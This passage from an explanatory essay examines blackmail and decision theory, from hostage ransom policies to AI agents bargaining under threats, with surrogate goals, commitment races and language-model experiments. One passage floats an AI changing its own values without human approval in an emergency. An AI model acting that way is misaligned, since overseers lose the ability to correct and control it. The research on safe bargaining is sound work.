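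This calculation combines two sets of data, and jihadists' hatred of the United States probably explains some of the difference in how they treated hostages. France allows a comparison within one country because it tried to move toward refusing ransoms in 2010. Of the 16 French deaths in New America's data, 12 came after a failed rescue that year. But France also began attempting more rescues, which contributed to some of those deaths, and it still paid some ransoms.

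The calculation also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. A ransom can buy weapons that kill other people, so a government might be right to refuse even if its refusal deterred nobody. Jenkins gives this as one reason to keep the American policy despite weak evidence that it deters kidnappers. The hostage bears most of the harm from the government's decision, whereas Fiona bears the harm from her own.

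Kidnappers may be a poor match for the selective blackmailer because many don't choose their victims by nationality. Jenkins reports that a 2015 study for West Point by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found that nationality affected what happened to jihadists' hostages but apparently not who was taken. Kidnappers often seized whoever they came across, and some criminal gangs sold their captives to terrorists. A kidnapper who seizes people this way is closer to an indiscriminate blackmailer, whom an FDT agent pays.

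Jenkins adds that kidnappers may not know about a government's policy or believe it. In the 1980s the United States secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. American families and companies have paid ransoms privately, and other governments have made concessions to free Americans. Kidnappers may also have motives that a refusal to pay doesn't remove, such as getting publicity or an excuse to murder a hostage and blame his government.

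Concessions probably encourage some kidnappers. In 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. The following year, kidnappers got 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Argentina's government refused concessions, but guerrillas there targeted companies instead, and ransom payments rose into the millions. A refuser's gain may therefore come partly at the expense of other targets. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organizations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions.

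Bans on paying ransom have a poor record too. Italy and Colombia both outlawed payments for a time, with little apparent effect. Jenkins warns that such laws can push negotiations underground and criminalize hostages' families. A ban on ransomware payments could also fail if companies paid secretly, or if gangs attacked any system they could break into without considering who would pay. It might work better against gangs that want only money, since they gain less from an unpaid attack than a terrorist can gain from murdering a hostage on camera, but the gangs would have to believe that their victims wouldn't pay. In the data Brandt and colleagues used for 2001 to 2013, kidnappers still won concessions in about one in ten cases involving American or British hostages.

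## AI agents that never give in to threats

Kidnappers have little reason to believe a government that says it will never pay, because it could pay in secret. The owner of an AI agent might be more convincing, because he could publish the agent's instructions, let people inspect its code and hand out copies for anyone to test.

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run his food delivery business from day to day. He publishes the agent's no-concession policy, under which it never gives anything up in response to a threat, however much refusing costs him on that occasion. Alice owns a rival business and also uses an AI agent. Her agent can demand that Bob's agent pull out of a district worth $1,000 to either business, and threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob if it stays. The advertisements would cost Bob $10,000 in lost trade. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based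 agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) uses the same kind of threat as its main example.

### When others can read the policy

A human blackmailer has to guess how his target thinks, but Yudkowsky and Soares allow their predictor to use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Nobody can simulate a person perfectly, but Alice's agent could run an exact copy of Bob's. Soares and Fallenstein's trading agent was already a target that could be copied this way.

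Copying also removes much of the doubt about whether FDT applies. A copy that runs the same code on the same message does the same computation, so the subjunctive dependence is as clear as it can be. The dependence is less clear if Alice's agent has studied an older version. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether a different output from one version of a language model would mean a different output from the next, and he doubts that the question has an answer. Bob can mostly ignore this puzzle, because to deter Alice he needs the older version to have refused as well.

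FDT also recommends refusing over a wider range of threat rates in Bob's case than in most of the earlier cases. If Alice's agent threatens every payer, FDT recommends refusing as long as the agent threatens fewer than 10% of refusers. In Mechanical Blackmail, the threshold is 0.1%.

Making the agent follow its published policy may be harder. Language models can answer the same message differently on different runs, and a failed threat costs Alice only $100, so threatening is worthwhile if Bob's agent gives in more than one time in eleven. If the agent refuses 90% of the time, a threat brings Alice $100 on average and costs her $90, so she makes it. Bob then loses $9,100 on average, compared with $1,000 if his agent always gave in.

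A copy also lets Alice's agent test thousands of wordings in private and send only the one that works, which no blackmailer could do with a human target. Bob might therefore publish the policy but keep the code secret, though Alice would then have less reason to believe him.

Bob also has to be someone who refuses threats. If he can overrule his agent, Alice can write to him instead, and he may well prefer losing $1,000 to losing $10,000. He could give up the power to overrule it, but he might need that power for other emergencies.

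Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think any of this bears on FDT, because he holds that decision theories are "theories of rationality, not of how to program an AI." On his view, Bob may be right to install the policy even though refusing would be irrational for anyone who has received Alice's threat. This distinction makes no difference to Bob when he publishes the policy. It could matter later if his agent can reconsider its rules, because an agent convinced that refusing is irrational might decide to give in. An agent convinced of FDT wouldn't, at least while it thought refusing was the better policy. But Bob could get the same protection from a rule that the agent can't change, whatever it believes about rationality.

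### The blackmailer's counter-move

Unlike an agent that never gives in, an agent that follows FDT gives in to indiscriminate blackmailers, because refusing wouldn't have kept them away. It refuses only selective ones. If Bob's agent followed FDT, Alice might therefore program hers to threaten everybody without looking at their policies. Bob's agent could read that program, see that its policy had made no difference, and leave the district.

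| | Bob's agent never gives in | Bob's agent gives in to threats it couldn't have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's agent threatens only likely payers** | No threat. Nobody loses anything | No threat. Nobody loses anything |
| **Alice's agent threatens everyone** | The ads run. Alice loses $100 and Bob $10,000 | Bob's agent leaves. Alice gains $1,000 and Bob loses $1,000 |

In the right-hand column, Alice gains $1,000 by threatening everyone. In the left-hand column, she loses $100 by doing so, and would prefer a selective agent that leaves Bob alone. An absolute refusal therefore protects Bob from being threatened if Alice takes it into account when she programs her agent. If she has already committed her agent to threatening everyone and carrying out its threats, the absolute refusal produces the worst result in the table for both of them.

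FDT's defenders reply that Bob's agent should consider why Alice's agent threatens everyone. If Alice programmed it that way because she expected agents like Bob's to pay, then her decision also depended on what Bob's agent would do, and under FDT Bob's agent should refuse. It should pay only if Alice would have built the same agent even if she had expected agents like Bob's to refuse.

Alice could respond by fixing her agent's policy even earlier, before she learns anything about Bob's, and making sure that her agent never reads anyone else's policy. Even then, she may have expected AI agents in general to give in, and it is unclear whether such a vague expectation depends on Bob's agent in the way FDT requires. Each owner now wants to settle on a policy first and leave the other to adapt.

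### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes this kind of contest between agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by the consequences of their options and don't care how those options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to anyone who has credibly committed to a threat. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

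The table has the same structure. If Alice's agent commits first, the best Bob's agent can do is lose $1,000. If Bob's agent commits first, the best Alice's agent can do is leave it alone. If each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, the advertisements run.

When Kokotajlo says "first", he means that an agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, regardless of when they were made. Bob could publish his policy in January and Alice could program her agent in June, but his policy wouldn't influence her or her agent if neither ever learned of it.

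In Mechanical Blackmail, the refuser's commitment counts as the earlier one by stipulation, because the blackmailer examines the target before deciding whether to start the program. FDT itself doesn't give the target this priority. Suppose Alice's agent also follows FDT and believes that Bob's agent will predict it. It works out which policy would do best given that prediction, and concludes that it should threaten everyone and carry out its threats. Bob's agent reasons the same way and concludes that it should refuse. Each conclusion is right if the other agent adapts, but they can't both adapt.

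A defender could say that the refuser only wants to be left alone, so her policy is the natural starting point and the blackmailer is the one who departs from it. That seems fair as a judgment about blame, but it doesn't make Alice's agent back down. The agent might back down if refusers were common enough. An agent that threatens everyone gains $1,000 from each payer and loses $100 on each refuser, so it loses money only if more than ten in eleven targets refuse. Alice would be foolish to build such an agent if nearly every target refuses, but Bob can't count on her to hold back if only half do.

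Kokotajlo mainly worries that the race rewards agents for committing before they have thought things through. An agent that waits can make a wiser commitment, but it may then have to accept one that another agent made in the meantime. He thinks this problem could be worse for AI systems than for people, since an AI system might bind itself to a devastating response just by changing its code. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, add that aggressive commitments will be more credible, and so more attractive, to agents that can check each other's code, though such agents could verify cooperative commitments in the same way.

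The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both lock in the demand before they find out that the other has too. Each AI could agree to drop its demand if the other's turns out to be incompatible, but an AI known to back down invites high demands, so each may prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

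*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, proposes that an agent avoid simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon found a possibly fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough that they deserve much more work.

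### What counts as a threat?

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but have different standards of fairness. Such agents can end up fighting. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents are dividing 100 new orders a day, and neither gets any unless they agree. Alice's business could handle all 100, but Bob's could handle only 50. The Nash bargaining solution picks the split with the largest product of the two gains, which is 50 orders each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have had, which is about 67 for Alice and 33 for Bob. If Alice's agent follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and asks for 60, the request is generous by that standard, but an agent for Bob that follows the Nash standard would treat it as bullying and retaliate.

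A no-concession policy therefore has to define a threat relative to some baseline. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a forum post, uses the case where the other party does nothing. In blackmail, both of your options are worse for you than this baseline, and one of them is better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, the other party's offer is better for you than the baseline. Alice's demand is blackmail by this test, because Bob would have kept both his district and his reputation if her agent had done nothing.

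But once a demand has arrived, the default is no longer possible, and the post raises the question of why it should still matter. You can't tell blackmail from trade by the payoffs of the remaining options, since you could describe not blowing up someone's car as a gift. Schwarz objects that FDT judges a refusal by a life in which the letter never came, which is no longer possible. But Bob's agent has to consider a life without the demand just to tell whether it has received a threat. Schwarz could accept this, because an agent can use the default to classify a message without using it to choose a reply.

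Doing nothing is also the wrong baseline in some cases. One commenter imagines a man who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if you give him $1,000. That feels like extortion, although the child would drown if he did nothing. Another commenter suggests that the baseline is what a person ought to do. This explains why the man's demand feels like extortion, but it requires Bob's agent to know what everyone owes to everyone else. Those obligations can be disputed, as when firefighters go on strike and the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public.

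A third suggestion is to ask what the other party would do if it didn't think of you as someone who responds to incentives. This is close to Parfit's distinction between threats and warnings, and it sorts most of the messages that Bob's agent might get:

| Message to Bob's agent | Would the sender do it anyway? | If the agent gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the district or we will run ads against you | No, the ads only cost money | It gives up $1,000 and attracts more threats |
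| Pay the overdue invoice or we will stop supplying you | Yes | It loses a supplier over a fair warning |
| Match this price or we will buy elsewhere | Yes, if the other seller is cheaper | It loses a customer over a hard bargain |
| Settle our claim or we will sue | Only if the claim is worth pursuing | It either pays for nothing or fights a case it will lose |

This test is weak because an opponent can arrange to pass it. Alice could bet against Bob's shares before sending her demand. Running the advertisements would then make her a profit, and her threat would count as a warning. A commenter on the post pointed out that others would likewise have a reason to make themselves sadistic so that their threats looked like offers. The natural answer is that they wouldn't have changed themselves if they hadn't expected the target to give in, but Bob's agent would then have to investigate how each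 sender came to have its preferences. If Bob publishes the definition along with the policy, Alice can also use it to word her demand.

Another commenter points out that you want traders to seek you out and blackmailers to choose somebody else. This distinction comes closest to what FDT needs, because refusing is useful only against people you would rather keep away. But it doesn't give Bob's agent a quick way to tell whether a message is a threat or an offer to trade. An agent that guesses wrong too often will lose more through quarrels with suppliers and customers than it saves by deterring Alice.

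### Giving the threat something harmless to aim at

If refusers will sometimes receive threats anyway, it would help to make a failed threat less damaging. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests giving an agent an additional, otherwise meaningless goal, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. An extortionist who would have threatened to kill the agent can threaten to make the sphere instead, and if she carries out that threat, nobody dies. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016.

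Oesterheld and colleagues use burned money as the surrogate. In Bob's case it would work as follows:

1. Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him.
2. He proves this to Alice, perhaps by letting her test a copy.
3. Alice's agent threatens to burn $100 unless Bob's leaves the district.
4. Bob's agent gives in or refuses exactly as often as it would have done if she had threatened to run the advertisements.
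5. If it refuses, Alice burns her $100 and Bob loses nothing.

Suppose Bob has dropped the no-concession policy, and his agent gives in to 60% of threats like this one.

| | Threat to run the ads | Threat to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's result if Bob's agent gives in | Gains $1,000 | Gains $1,000 |
| Alice's result if it refuses | Loses $100 | Loses $100 |
| Alice's average gain | $560 | $560 |
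| Bob's loss if his agent gives in | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Bob's loss if it refuses | $10,000 | $0 |
| Bob's average loss | $4,600 | $600 |

Bob saves $4,000 on average, and Alice has no more reason to make a threat than before. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so Bob might make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats about advertisements.

Alice has to believe that the agent really minds if she burns her money. Bob doesn't care whether she does, so he will be tempted to tell his agent to refuse every time. If Alice suspects this, she will go back to threatening advertisements. The surrogate must also be something that hardly ever comes up otherwise, or the agent will waste effort preventing it. According to Baumann, Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and objected that an agent that truly dreaded the sphere would want to protect itself with a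 second surrogate, and so on. Baumann would prevent this by stopping the agent from changing its goals again. He adds that an updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals at all, since it could adopt the policy of taking such threats seriously.

The main objection is that a surrogate goal can make threats more attractive. Suppose attacking Bob in advertisements would expose Alice to a lawsuit that she expects to cost her $2,000. A failed threat would then cost her $2,100, and with a 60% chance of success she would lose $240 on average, so she wouldn't make it. Burning her own $100 would give Bob nothing to sue over. If Bob's agent treats the two threats alike, Alice can expect to gain $560 from a threat she would not otherwise make, and Bob loses $600 on average instead of nothing. He could avoid this by having his agent respond only if she threatened to burn $2,100, but he would need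 to know how much she expects a lawsuit to cost her. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem, in which only the threatener knows what it would cost her to carry out each threat.

The idea can also encourage higher demands. CLR compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Agents that expect a clash to be harmless may ask for more at the start, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to take part. The order of steps could therefore matter. If Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal and then lets it decide how stubborn to be, the agent has something to lose from a failed threat. But if Bob decides this himself, knowing that failed threats won't hurt him, he has an incentive to make the agent too stubborn.

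A surrogate goal could also help an agent that never gives in. If Alice's agent mistakes Bob's agent for one that gives in and threatens to burn money, the failed threat does Bob no harm. Extortionists lose income when others adopt a policy of never giving in, so they might want to punish those who do. Baumann therefore suggests introducing the surrogate goal first, so that the punishment is aimed at the surrogate. But an extortionist who wanted to make an example of Bob could still run the advertisements.

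### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it, and if both send armies to claim it, they fight a devastating war. To avoid this, each country tells its commission not to raise an army, and to treat two competing unarmed claims as if they were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before, but if they would have gone to war, they now make rival claims without fighting.

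The argument relies on two assumptions about the commissions. They never choose an option if another would be better whatever the other side does, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of the payoffs. The countries don't need to predict what the commissions will do or agree on what would be fair, which is useful when two AIs have incompatible standards of fairness.

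Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, analyze a version of Chicken that fits a contest between Alice's and Bob's agents over the district. Each agent can dare or swerve. Bob's agent can also concede everything, which gives Alice 8 and Bob 0, but it would never choose to because swerving is always better for Bob. Alice and Bob agree that their agents will write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and they fix in advance the result that each pair of slips will produce.

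| What the agents choose | Original contest (Alice, Bob) | Result under the agreement (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Alice's dares, Bob's swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice's swerves, Bob's dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each agent has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and neither owner does worse in any row. If only Alice's agent dares, Bob's agent concedes everything and Alice gives Bob 3 of her 8. If both dare, a lottery decides whether the agents carry out the original clash or both swerve. The clash has to come up about 42% of the time to produce an average of −2, so the agreement makes the worst outcome less likely but still possible.

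Other versions need different kinds of trust. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the other side can check afterward, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), agents keep their original demands and renegotiate only if those demands clash. Each agent's program then proposes a less destructive outcome, and the programs adopt it if their proposals match.

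The agents still have to agree on which improvement to adopt. Alice could propose one that gives her most of the gains, Bob could propose one that gives him most of them, and each could commit to accepting nothing else. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in randomly generated games that allowing payments made improvements available much more often but tended to make bargaining over them harder. If the agents disagree, they play the original game, so they may again race to commit first, this time over smaller gains.

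Bob's policy could also prevent the agreement. An agent with a blunt rule against conceding anything under threat might reject it, because handing over the district for a payment of 3 looks like a concession. CLR worries that AI developers might rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but this would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anyone.

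### How language models respond to threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal, which also gave them some evidence about how models react to blackmail. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a business directory. Each scenario came with an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers usually sampled 20 answers for each threat.

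In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as frequently as they gave in to real ones. The researchers suspect that models have seen few pointless threats in their training text. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, the victim usually has some reason to mind. The researchers then rewrote the instructions so that the models' answers varied more and no longer gave in to pointless threats. The final results therefore don't show how often the models would give in without the rewritten instructions, but the early trials suggest that agents may not follow any policy on threats by default.

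A simple instruction to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods made the models respond to surrogate threats almost exactly as they responded to ordinary ones. One was to train a model on examples. The other split the job into three separate conversations:

1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the message as the equivalent ordinary threat.
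3. The model answers the rewritten message without seeing the original.

Keeping the conversations separate matters because a model that knows nobody will really get hurt may be less inclined to give in. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behavior by at most about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. GPT-3.5 was an exception because it refused to rewrite the threats so often that the researchers had answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

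These experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. In work from 2024, Oesterheld and others also gave a range of models written questions about Newcomb-like problems. The more capable models leaned further toward EDT on questions where decision theorists disagree. This doesn't suggest that they would refuse blackmail, because an EDT agent pays once the threat has arrived.

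There is less evidence about newer models. In April 2026 CLR reported that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of explanation, but called this anecdotal. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for testing whether models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements.

Bob would have to test his own agent. If the agent gave in to a certain message one time in eleven, often enough for Alice's threat to break even, it would have less than a 5% chance of refusing that message 32 times in a row. So 32 straight refusals would be good evidence that the message wasn't worth sending, but Alice's agent could send a different one.
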